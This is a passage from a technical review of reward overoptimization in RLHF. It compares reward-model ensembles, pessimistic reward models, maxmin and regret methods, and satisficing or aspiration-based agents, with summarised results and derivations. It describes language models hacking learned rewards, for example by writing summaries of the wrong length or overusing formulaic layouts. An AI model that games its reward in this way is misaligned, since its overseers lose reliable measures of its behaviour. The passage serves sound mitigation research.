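A planner with no historical data could set the target as a percentage of the best prediction. For example, if the cheapest schedule for a power grid is predicted to cost $1 million a day, the operator might accept up to $1.1 million. This is simple, but the target then depends on the same estimate whose errors it is meant to guard against. If the true cost of every schedule is 20% above its estimate, even the cheapest one will miss the target.

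The same shortcut would be risky for an agent with a learned reward. In the three-policy example, 40% of the best estimate gives a threshold of 4.8, which is high enough to make a robust satisficer pick C, the policy furthest from the data. If a wider search found a policy with an even more inflated estimate, the threshold would rise too. A threshold based on the reference policy's past performance, like the one in Sussex, would not change.

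## How well do pessimistic rules work on learned rewards?

Researchers can test a pessimistic rule directly on a learned reward if a larger reward model stands in for the true reward, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. In the first tests of this kind, researchers trained several reward models and treated disagreement between them as a sign of error. In later tests, they have looked for errors that several models might all share.

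### Several reward models at once

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with five proxy reward models instead of one. All five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance, all of which are special cases of entropic risk.

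With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the lowest score and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, even with flipped labels. The plain average overoptimized with flipped labels, since one badly inflated score can raise the average. All three methods improved the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

The two pessimistic methods reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, but did not stop it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to stop overoptimization, and it significantly reduced performance.

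Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found out why pessimism had not eliminated reward hacking. They pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, so groups with varied pretraining were more robust.

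Even in the varied groups, the models had errors in common. Summarizers wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. A penalty for disagreement could not remove these errors because the models agreed on them. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score generally worked less well than the other ways of combining scores.

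Training many reward models is also expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper versions, in which the reward models share most of one network and differ only in a final layer or in small added modules. In one comparison it cites, the added modules were more effective against reward hacking. But reward models that share a network lack the varied pretraining that helped most in the 2023 experiments.

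### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Many reward models fit the same comparisons, and five random seeds produce only five of them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for a pessimistic one instead. They start with an ordinary reward model and train it further to minimize

(score of its favourite answers − score of the reference policy's answers) + weight × error on the comparisons.

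The favourite answers are the winners of best-of-n sampling. The first part of the formula pushes their scores down, and the second part keeps the reward model consistent with people's comparisons. An answer can therefore keep a high score only if those comparisons support it. This is a form of maxmin that uses the reference policy as the baseline for every score.

In the main test, a model with a billion parameters summarized Reddit posts, and a larger language model judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one.

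| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 193 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 12 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114 |

On this task, pessimism could replace the usual KL penalty but hardly improved on it. Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, while the policy trained with the pessimistic one moved far from the reference policy without harm. A KL penalty would have prevented that movement. The pessimistic model alone did only 0.6 points better than the ordinary one with a penalty, and combining pessimism with the penalty was worse than using either alone.

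The results were better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The same model labelled the training comparisons and scored the final answers, so the researchers knew the true reward exactly. The pessimistic method scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and 95.0% for a method that trains directly on the comparisons.

### A guarantee from correlation alone

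*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies maxmin to a much larger uncertainty set. The true reward can be any function whose correlation with the proxy is ρ over the reference policy's behaviour, a condition that builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy. Despite the set's size, its worst case has a simple formula.

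The proxy and the true reward are first rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The reference policy then scores 0, and every gain is in standard deviations. G is the new policy's average proxy reward, X is its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, and L is the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. The derivation has five steps.

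1. The average of any reward under the new policy equals the average of L × reward under the reference policy. Because the rescaled rewards average 0 under the reference policy, (L − 1) × reward has the same average.
2. Split the true reward into ρ × proxy + √(1 − ρ²) × error. The error also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and it is uncorrelated with the proxy.
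3. Under the new policy, the proxy part contributes ρG.
4. The error does most damage if it is lowest where L − 1 is highest, that is, on the actions that the new policy has made likelier. The average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy is X. The proxy accounts for G² of this, which leaves X − G² for the error to exploit.
5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy cannot be lower than −√(X − G²), and the worst function in the set reaches this limit.

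The guaranteed gain over the reference policy is therefore

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √(X − G²).

Suppose ρ = 0.6, so that √(1 − ρ²) = 0.8, and compare a small change to the reference policy with a large one.

| Change | G | X | ρG | Largest shortfall | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Large | 2 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

A plain maximizer prefers the large change, while a maxmin agent prefers the small one. The formula has the same form as the worst rewards of policies A, B and C, with ρG as the estimated reward, √(X − G²) as the error scale and √(1 − ρ²) as the horizon h. A designer could use it to calculate an error scale for a policy like C instead of guessing it, but would still have to guess ρ. The formula gives no guarantee for a policy that does anything the reference policy never does, because X is infinite for such a policy.

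Laidlaw and colleagues had already proposed ORPO, which subtracts a multiple of √X from the proxy reward. Unlike ORPO, the maxmin formula doesn't penalize the part of the change that directly raises the proxy. It also gives a weak proxy less weight relative to the penalty than ORPO does. At ρ = 0.3, the penalty's weight is 3.2 times the proxy's in the maxmin formula and 0.95 times in ORPO.

### Results in five environments

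Liu, Sun and Zheng trained agents on the proxy in five environments and then measured the true reward.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed, acceleration and distance between cars | The same, with commuting time in place of speed |
| Pandemic | Infections, and how strict and steady the restrictions are | The same, plus political cost |
| Glucose | The patient's expected costs | The patient's health risk |
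| Tomatoes | Watered tomatoes, plus a large bonus for reaching a sprinkler | Watered tomatoes |
| Language model | A reward model with 70 million parameters | A reward model with 8 billion parameters |

The next table compares maxmin with ORPO. The last two columns show the guaranteed gain from the formula, in standard deviations.

| Environment | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maxmin | Guaranteed gain, ORPO | Guaranteed gain, maxmin |
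|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Maxmin has the better guarantee in every row, often by a huge margin. It was likely to win on this measure because the maxmin agent was trained to maximize it, at the same value of ρ. On the true reward, maxmin beat ORPO in two environments and lost in three. In the language-model test, maxmin beat a group of five reward models with averaged scores, which reached 16.12.

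Even the two wins may be due mostly to insufficient training in ORPO rather than to maxmin. Both methods need an estimate of L, except in the language-model test. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the network that supplies this estimate in ORPO had been trained too little. When they trained it for longer, ORPO scored −11.1 in the pandemic environment and −48,300 in the glucose environment, almost the same as maxmin.

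All the guaranteed gains in the table are negative. Keeping the reference policy would have guaranteed a gain of 0, so it ranks higher under the maxmin rule than the trained policies in all five environments. Training therefore failed to find the best policy under its own objective. The maxmin policies all achieved higher true reward than the reference policy, but the proof had not guaranteed this.

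A fairer comparison used 1,000 random weightings of the true reward's features, all consistent with a given ρ. In the traffic and pandemic environments, maxmin had the highest average reward and the least variation over a wide range of ρ. This suggests maxmin protects against more than the single worst reward function, although the test still drew its true rewards from the kind of set that maxmin assumes.

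Requiring the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features helped more. This second version of the method scored −675 in traffic, close to ORPO, and −9.9 in the pandemic, the best result of any method. It was also the only one to guarantee a gain over the reference policy for every allowed weighting of the proxy's features, by 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When the researchers instead used the features of the true reward, such as political cost, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee does not extend to features that the designer forgot.

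The worst-case weights can also show a designer what to check. For the maxmin policy in traffic, almost all the weight fell on the distance between cars.

### Choosing ρ

The agent can't measure ρ without seeing the true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng say there is no principled way to choose it. They trained a policy at each value from 0.1 to 0.9 and say they kept the one with the best worst case. They used 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and the language model.

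This procedure doesn't use the true reward, so it is more realistic than tuning ORPO on it. But a higher ρ shrinks the uncertainty set, so a policy whose proxy reward is above the reference policy's gets a better worst-case score just because the proxy is assumed to be better. The ρ chosen for tomatoes also doesn't fit the stated rule. In the full results, the best worst case is at ρ = 0.2, while ρ = 0.4 has the highest true reward.

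The choice of ρ matters a lot. Nine values were tested in each of the four environments other than the language model, and the maxmin policy's true reward was lower than the reference policy's in 23 of the 36 cases. In traffic, it improved on the reference policy only when ρ was 0.3 or 0.4. ORPO did about as badly at the corresponding settings, falling below the reference policy in 21 of 36 cases, but those settings cover only a narrow part of the range its users would normally search.

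If a designer can obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, they can estimate ρ and put a confidence interval around it. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest using the lower end of the interval for caution. Without such a sample, they suggest starting with a moderate value, because very low values made the agent too cautious and very high ones made it rely too heavily on the proxy. That advice would have failed in the glucose environment, where every value below 0.7 left the patient worse off than the reference policy did.

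### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the problem with maxmin is that it protects the worst-case reward. They use minimax regret instead, which limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy in hindsight.

They trained a language model with half a billion parameters against one reward model and scored it with a larger one. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. The baselines were PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, and GRPO, a variant that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The table shows each method's largest gain in true reward over the starting model during training, and its proxy reward at that point.

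| Method | Peak true reward | Proxy reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Several reward models, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Several reward models, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward (maxmin) | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Maxmin did worse than no pessimism, and so did both ways of combining several reward models, in contrast to the results of Coste and colleagues.

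Wang and colleagues explain the poor result for maxmin with the mathematics of a single prompt. They let the errors in the proxy rewards add up to at most some budget across all the possible answers. To lower the agent's reward, an adversary would spend the whole budget on the answer the agent gives most often. The maxmin agent therefore maximizes

average proxy reward − budget × probability of its likeliest answer.

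The penalty is the same whether the agent's most likely answer has the best or worst proxy score, so the agent can reduce it only by spreading probability more evenly across answers. An adversary who wants to cause regret would instead add the budget to a good answer that the agent rarely gives. To guard against this, the agent puts more probability on answers with high proxy scores, since those are the most likely to turn out best.

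Suppose there are three possible answers and an error budget of 20 points.

| Answer | Proxy reward | Probability under maxmin | Probability under worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| Second | 9 | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Third | 2 | 33.3% | 8.3% |

The maxmin agent gives the third answer a third of the time, although the proxy scores it far below the others. This guarantees an average reward of 0.3 points, whereas an even split between the first two answers would guarantee only −0.5. The regret-based agent mostly avoids the third answer, and its largest possible regret is 11.4 points, compared with 16.3 for the even split.

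Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all the answers correctly, the regret rule gets at least as much true reward as maxmin. That is a good reason to prefer the regret rule to maxmin, but not to a plain maximizer, which would then give the best answer every time. The regret rule can beat plain maximization only on prompts where the proxy's ranking is wrong.

The explanation also only partly fits the experiment. An agent that was merely too cautious should have gained little proxy reward, but at its peak the maxmin agent had gained slightly more than the regret-based agent and had moved about as far from the starting model. Yet its true reward had risen only about half as much, which the single-prompt analysis doesn't explain.

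The regret criterion alone did not beat the baselines either. In training, the method adds a bonus to the proxy reward of high-scoring answers that the agent rarely gives. The simpler version gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer and did slightly worse than PPO. The version that reached 1.43 spreads the bonus over several answers and increases the error budget as the policy moves away from the starting model. Increasing the budget this way fits the evidence that reward models are least reliable far from their data. The comparison also includes no method with an ordinary KL penalty, which had almost matched the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues.

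The "true" reward in this test is another learned model from the same family of networks as the proxy. If both models overrate long or flattering answers, their shared error will look like success. Eisenstein and colleagues had the same worry about their larger reward model, which had learned from the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so they also used a separate language model to judge the answers.

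Wang and colleagues also used the larger model to set the regret method's initial error budget and to tune other settings, though never to update the policy. A developer could replace the larger model with a modest number of human judgements, at some cost. They would need more judgements to find where the true reward peaks, because it can still decline under every method compared once the policy has moved too far from the starting model.

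## How well do satisficing rules work on learned objectives?

In most tests of satisficing rules, the agent has an easier task than a language model with a fixed reward model, because it sees a noisy measurement of the true reward after each action and learns from it. A few researchers have applied satisficing to language models, mainly by setting thresholds on some of the rewards.

### Learning a reward while an adversary interferes

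The simplest learning problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) defines a robust satisficing version in which the agent looks for machines that are likely enough to pay at least a threshold amount. Here "robust" refers to the chance of a good payout, so this agent, unlike an info-gap agent, doesn't allow for errors of unknown size.

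In 2025, Saday and colleagues came closer to info-gap by turning the fragility rule (RS-1) and the info-gap rule (RS-2) into learning algorithms. In each round, the agent picks an action, an adversary shifts it, and the agent sees the shifted action and roughly what reward it earned. The agent then fits a Gaussian process to these results. This statistical model estimates the reward for every possible action, with a margin of error that is narrow near actions the agent has tried.

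Both algorithms are optimistic. They take the top of each margin of error as if it were the true reward, then apply the rule.

- **AdveRS-1** picks the action with the smallest fragility on these optimistic rewards.
- **AdveRS-2** picks the action that could be shifted furthest before its optimistic reward fell below the threshold.

If an action looks good only because the agent knows little about it, the agent tries it, sees a poor reward and corrects its estimate.

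The main measure of success is lenient regret, which adds up the shortfalls below the threshold and does not offset them with rewards above it. AdveRS-2 has the stronger guarantee. If no shift is larger than the best available critical radius, its lenient regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds for a common class of smooth reward functions. AdveRS-1's bound does not require this condition, but it has an extra term proportional to the total size of the shifts.

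No algorithm can avoid that extra term in general. Suppose the reward equals the agent's position on a line from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 1. Only position 1 meets the threshold, so an adversary who can push the agent back by 0.1 will leave it at least 0.1 short in every round.

### Right and wrong radii

Saday and colleagues compared their algorithms with STABLEOPT, a maxmin algorithm that must be given a radius, the farthest the adversary can shift an action. On an artificial reward function, with shifts small enough for the threshold to be achievable, AdveRS-2 learned to meet the threshold. STABLEOPT kept falling short when its radius was half or four times the true value. AdveRS-1 did not always meet the threshold, but it did better than STABLEOPT with a wrong radius. When the researchers tripled the shifts, no algorithm could keep meeting the threshold, and a compromise between the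 two rules (RS-G with p = 2) had the lowest regret.

Another test on the same function used random shifts, five thresholds and five maxmin radii from 0.10 to 2.00. The table shows the average lenient regret, with the radius in brackets.

| Threshold | RS-1 | RS-2 | Maxmin, best radius | Maxmin, worst radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 (1.52) | 0.50 (0.10) |
| −20 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.38 (1.52) | 2.01 (2.00) |
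| −10 | 1.36 | 0.72 | 1.00 (1.05) | 6.75 (2.00) |
| 0 | 4.36 | 1.99 | 2.22 (0.10) | 15.75 (2.00) |
| 10 | 12.81 | 3.14 | 3.25 (0.10) | 25.72 (2.00) |

RS-2 had the lowest regret at every threshold, though maxmin with the best radius was always close. The best radius shrank as the threshold rose, which the link between the two rules predicts. With a badly guessed radius, maxmin could have eight times as much regret as RS-2. However, the measure favours RS-2 because it doesn't count any reward a maxmin agent earns above the threshold.

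RS-1 did worse than the best maxmin radius throughout, probably because the large shifts it guards against were rare in this test.

The same researchers also simulated insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. Patients estimate the carbohydrates in a meal before choosing a dose, and the simulated estimates were typically wrong by about the amount in two slices of bread. The aim was to keep blood glucose close to a target level after the meal. STABLEOPT did best when its radius matched the typical error, but both satisficing algorithms beat it when the radius was three times too large or too small. None of the algorithms learned to keep glucose within the target range consistently.

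In a third task, tuning a controller to balance a pendulum on a cart, AdveRS-2 beat STABLEOPT even when STABLEOPT had the right radius. One possible reason is that an agent needs much less data to find a good-enough option than to find the best one.

### An earlier version with shifting conditions

Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023) had already combined the fragility rule with a Gaussian process in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*. Their agent, RoBOS, expects conditions to follow one distribution, such as a particular spread of meal sizes, but the true distribution is different. RoBOS picks the action that is least fragile to this difference, and nobody disturbs the action itself.

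On an artificial function, maxmin found the one satisfactory action only when its radius matched the true shift, while RoBOS found it without knowing the shift. In the insulin simulator, maxmin could beat RoBOS when its radius was exactly right, but did worse when the radius was too large or too small.

A good threshold also helped RoBOS. In the artificial test, Saday and colleagues set it at 60% of the highest possible reward, which a designer who is still learning the reward would not know. The insulin experiment required a blood glucose level within 10 milligrams per decilitre of the target. This threshold is more realistic, because doctors already work with safe ranges for blood glucose.

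These experiments support the claim that a sensible threshold can be easier to choose than a radius. They are less informative about learned rewards, because the agents kept receiving evidence about the true reward. In one test, Saday and colleagues gave the Gaussian process the wrong assumptions about the shape of the function, and AdveRS-2 still did well. But with a fixed reward model, an optimistic agent that chose an overrated answer would see the same inflated score again and have no reason to change its estimate.

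### Thresholds in a language model

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models with several learned rewards. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping the others, such as harmlessness, above thresholds. It changes how the model picks each token and requires no further training.

To pick the next token, SITAlign takes ten candidates and estimates the helpfulness and harmlessness of the answers that each could lead to. It then multiplies each candidate's original probability by

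exp((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness) / penalty strength),

and rescales the results to add up to one. The weight λ is zero if the answers would meet the harmlessness threshold anyway, and rises if they wouldn't. Finding the exact λ for every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximation.

The researchers chose the harmlessness threshold by using GPT-4 to evaluate answers from an ordinary model. The reward model scored these answers between −36 and 0, and GPT-4 rated more than 90% of those scoring at least −12 as harmless.

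With GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards, and SITAlign stayed above the harmlessness threshold. In a test with humour as the second reward, the improvement in helpfulness was about 10%. The weighted-sum method scored better on the second reward, so part of SITAlign's advantage comes from choosing a different trade-off. Putting less weight on harmlessness in the weighted sum might have narrowed the gap.

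Raising the threshold made answers less helpful, and beyond a certain point it no longer made them noticeably more harmless. This supports the idea that a model can be harmless enough, at least as GPT-4 judges it.

SITAlign has two weaknesses as a defence against errors in the reward. First, its threshold applies to the average over replies. Suppose a model has two possible replies, one with a helpfulness of 8 and a harmlessness of −20, the other with a helpfulness of 6 and a harmlessness of −8. A threshold of −12 allows the model to give the more harmful reply a third of the time, because the average harmlessness is then exactly −12.

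It also leaves no margin for error. Whenever meeting the threshold reduces helpfulness, the exact solution has an average harmlessness of exactly −12, so its info-gap robustness is zero. A robust version would require a higher score from answers whose harmlessness is more uncertain. The −12 also came from ordinary answers, and the score may mean something different for answers selected by a search.

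SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, so it can overoptimize that reward. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization and suggests the question for future research.

### Agents that aim for a range

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, a project on agents that do not maximize at all. Each agent receives an aspiration, a range in which some quantity should fall. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output.

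SatisfIA distinguishes aspiration-based agents from satisficers, which still have an objective for which more is better. A satisficer told to harvest at least ten apples could strip the whole orchard. An aspiration-based agent would be told to harvest ten apples on average, which rules this out.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm for such agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. It can handle several quantities at once, but a single quantity is enough to show how it works.

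1. The agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could reach after each action.
2. It picks a candidate action by any criterion it likes, such as safety.
3. If the aspiration lies outside that action's range, the agent moves it to the nearest point inside the range. It then finds a second action that errs in the opposite direction.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average come out right.

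Suppose a robot should pick ten apples on average and can choose between two orchards. One yields between 0 and 6 apples per trip and the other between 12 and 20. The robot aims for 6 in the first and 12 in the second, and goes to the first a third of the time. It averages ten apples, although it never picks ten on any one trip. Dima and Heitzig's team suggest that an agent could reduce this variation by preferring actions whose totals vary little.

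After each action, the agent has to adjust its aspiration to the outcome. It keeps the same relative position within the new range. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a range of 0 to 10 or one with a range of 10 to 40. The average range is 5 to 25, and an aspiration of 10 lies a quarter of the way up. The agent then aims a quarter of the way up whichever range it gets, at 2.5 or 17.5, so its average aspiration is still 10.

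Dima and colleagues prove that this method fulfils any achievable aspiration, assuming that the agent has a correct model of its environment and never returns to an earlier state. The proof covers only the quantity as the agent measures it, so if the agent counts leaves as apples, the ten "apples" it returns with may include leaves.

### Aspiration versus robustness

An aspiration-based agent doesn't account for how wrong its estimates might be. Suppose it must choose among policies A, B and C, and its aspiration is to earn an estimated 7 points on average. It could always use B, or it could use A five eighths of the time and C three eighths of the time. Both plans have an estimated average of 7, but at h = 2 the worst case is 3 points for B and 1.25 for the mixture. With R_c = 3, B has a robustness of 2 and the mixture only 1.4.

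The two ideas could be combined. An aspiration usually leaves the agent with many acceptable actions, and Dima and colleagues suggest favouring those that are safer by some other standard. Their examples include staying close to a default policy and avoiding states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. Robustness to errors in the reward could be another standard.

### When the agent has to learn its values

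Clément Dumas tested earlier versions of the idea during an internship with Heitzig. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* describes agents that learn from experience how much reward each action leads to, instead of calculating it from a model of the world.

The simplest agent always aimed for a fixed position between the lowest and highest values it had learned. On a repeated slot-machine task, its total reward rose linearly with that position. In a boat-racing game, the relationship was curved, so a designer could not tell in advance which position would produce a given reward.

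Dumas then tried two ways of giving the agent a target for its total reward. The first subtracted each reward from the target as it arrived. This is simple, but the remaining target can become impossible to meet. For example, an agent that aims for 10 points and gets 15 at the first step would then have to lose 5. The second rescaled the target to fit the range still possible, much as the later planning algorithm does.

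The rescaling method is sounder in theory, but the simpler method worked better in practice. Early in training, the learned values were too low, so the agent chose the highest-reward actions to reach its target and overshot. It later learned to avoid reward towards the end of each episode to bring the average back down. When Dumas trained the upper and lower limits separately and for ten times as long, rescaling matched the simpler method on the slot machines and the boat race. It still did poorly on a task that required crossing an empty grid.

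An aspiration-based agent needs more accurate values than a maximizer does. A maximizer only has to identify the best action, so it makes the same choice if all its values are 2 points too high. With the same error, an agent that aims for 10 points would get 8. This is a serious problem for rewards learned from comparisons, which have no natural zero.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) use a quantity very close to info-gap robustness in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. During training, their language model writes several answers to each prompt. If an answer scores above the group's average, the training makes such answers more likely, and if it scores below, less likely. The researchers ask how much the reward model would have to change before an answer crossed the average. For changes to the reward model's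 final layer, the smallest such change is

(distance between the answer's score and the average score) / (distance between the answer's features and the average features).

The features are the numbers the final layer uses to calculate the score. For an answer that scores above the group's average, this is the info-gap formula, with that average as the threshold and the distance between features as the error scale.

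The method, SignCert-PO, then fixes the size of the error and trains on the worst case. Suppose two answers each beat the average by 2 points, with feature distances of 1 and 8, and the allowed error is 0.5. The worst-case lead is 1.5 points for the first and −2 for the second, so the model learns to give the second answer less often despite its high score. Although the method measures robustness, training on the worst case is closer to maxmin with a fixed h.

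Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO using a larger model's verdicts as the true reward. A billion-parameter model trained with SignCert-PO to summarize Reddit posts beat human-written summaries 60% of the time, against 21% with ordinary training and 47% with the best pessimistic alternative. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six comparisons, though some of the leads were small. In the sixth, it won 66% of the time, against 78% for a method that changes how the reward model is trained. The researchers chose every method's settings by its win rate under the true reward, which a developer could not do without collecting new judgements.

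SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When the penalty was very small, the true reward collapsed with or without the method. At larger penalties, the method improved the true reward.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether choosing the policy with the greatest info-gap robustness works on a learned reward model. Such a test could train a proxy on labels from a larger gold model, as Gao and colleagues did, and set R_c from the reference policy's past performance. A robust satisficer, a maxmin agent and an entropic-risk maximizer would then choose among the same policies, using error scales estimated without the gold model. Researchers would measure how often each agent's choice met R_c on the gold reward and, when it missed, by how much. Repeating the test with wider searches would show whether the calculated robustness still predicts success when the search favours policies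 that the proxy overrates.

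## Does either rule limit how hard the agent optimizes?

Neither robust satisficing nor pessimistic maximizing limits how hard the agent optimizes by itself. Suppose policies A, B and C kept their estimates of 4, 7 and 12 but all had an error scale of 1. Robust satisficing would pick C at every threshold that any policy could meet, because C would have the largest margin. Maxmin and entropic-risk maximization would each deduct the same amount from all three estimates, so they would also pick C at any level of pessimism. If a wider search then found a policy with an estimate of 50 and the same error scale, all three rules would switch to it.

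So the error scales caused the restraint in the three-policy example. The rules limit how hard the agent optimizes only if those scales grow fast enough as it moves away from the reference policy.

### How fast the error has to grow

Suppose an agent can move any distance d from the reference policy, and its estimated gain over that policy is d points. The threshold R_c is now a required gain. The table shows where each rule stops if R_c is above zero.

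| Error scale at distance d | Robust satisficing | Maxmin | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never stops | never stops | never stops |
| 0.5d | never stops | never stops if h is below 2, never starts if h is above 2 | stops at d = 4β |
| 0.1d² | stops at d = 2R_c | stops at d = 5/h | stops at d = ∛(50β) |

In the middle row, the robustness at distance d is 2 − 2R_c/d, which approaches 2 as d grows, so the satisficer always gains a little robustness by going further. An agent using entropic risk stops because its deduction depends on the square of the error scale and so grows faster than the estimated gain.

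In the last row, the satisficer stops where the estimated gain is twice the threshold. If it needs 1 point it moves a distance of 2, and if it needs 3 points it moves a distance of 6. A designer who raises the threshold R_c, hoping for a better result, therefore also makes the agent optimize harder.

With a threshold of zero, by contrast, the satisficer keeps the reference policy, because that policy already meets the threshold with no error.

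### What a correlation guarantees

The maxmin formula of Liu, Sun and Zheng replaces these invented error scales with calculated ones. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy, the true gain of a new policy is at least

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √(X − G²),

where G is its gain in proxy reward and X its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, with both rewards measured in standard deviations. A maxmin agent fixes ρ and maximizes this gain, but a satisficer can instead fix the gain it needs and ask how weak the correlation could be before the guarantee fails.

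For a required gain of zero and a positive G, the answer takes three steps.

1. The guarantee holds if ρG is at least √(1 − ρ²) × √(X − G²).
2. Squaring both sides gives ρ²G² ≥ (1 − ρ²)(X − G²).
3. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves ρ²X ≥ X − G², so ρ must be at least √(1 − G²/X).

A policy is more robust when this number is lower. One policy, Q, might gain more proxy reward than another, P, but move much further.

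| Policy | G | X | Lowest ρ for a gain of 0 | Lowest ρ for a gain of 0.5 | Guaranteed gain at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.911 | 0.46 |
| Q | 2 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.865 | 0.73 |

Between these two, a satisficer that only wants to avoid doing worse than the reference policy picks P, while a maxmin agent that assumes ρ = 0.9 picks Q. The satisficer switches to Q when its required gain reaches about 0.26. At a required gain of 0.5, for example, P's proxy reward exceeds the requirement by so little that P would meet it only if the correlation were almost perfect. The maxmin agent prefers the reference policy to both when ρ is below 0.71, and it switches from P to Q as ρ rises past 0.82.

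The ratio G²/X doesn't change if the agent dilutes a policy by mixing it with the reference policy. Following Q half the time and the reference policy the other half gives G = 1 and X = 2.5, which again requires a correlation of 0.77. As the share of Q rises, the error grows in proportion to the gain, as in the middle row of the first table. A satisficer with a threshold above zero would therefore never dilute Q, and a maxmin agent would use it either at full strength or not at all.

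Both agents stop because more proxy reward gets harder to find. Suppose the reference policy's proxy scores follow a normal distribution, and the agent multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(c × score), as RLHF with a KL penalty does. Then G = c, the KL divergence is c²/2, and X = exp(c²) − 1, which soon grows much faster than G².

| Gain the satisficer requires | Proxy gain G it chooses | KL divergence | Lowest ρ that is enough |
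|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.98 |

A maxmin agent stops at a proxy gain of 0.39 if it assumes a correlation of ρ = 0.5, at 1.0 if it assumes 0.9, and at 1.65 if it assumes 0.99. Both rules limit how hard the agent optimizes here, and the limit depends on one setting in each, the assumed correlation for maxmin and the target for satisficing. If the designer sets either too high, the agent optimizes too hard.

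The satisficer also has to know the units of the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the mean and spread of that reward under the reference policy don't affect which policy maxmin picks. But they matter to a satisficer that needs, say, 5 points more than the reference policy earns, because the formula is in standard deviations of the true reward, which nobody has observed.

### Flaws close to the reference policy

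This assumes that distance is a fair guide to error. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that distance sets at most an upper limit on error. An agent can move far in a direction where the proxy is accurate, or a short way towards a flaw the proxy had from the start.

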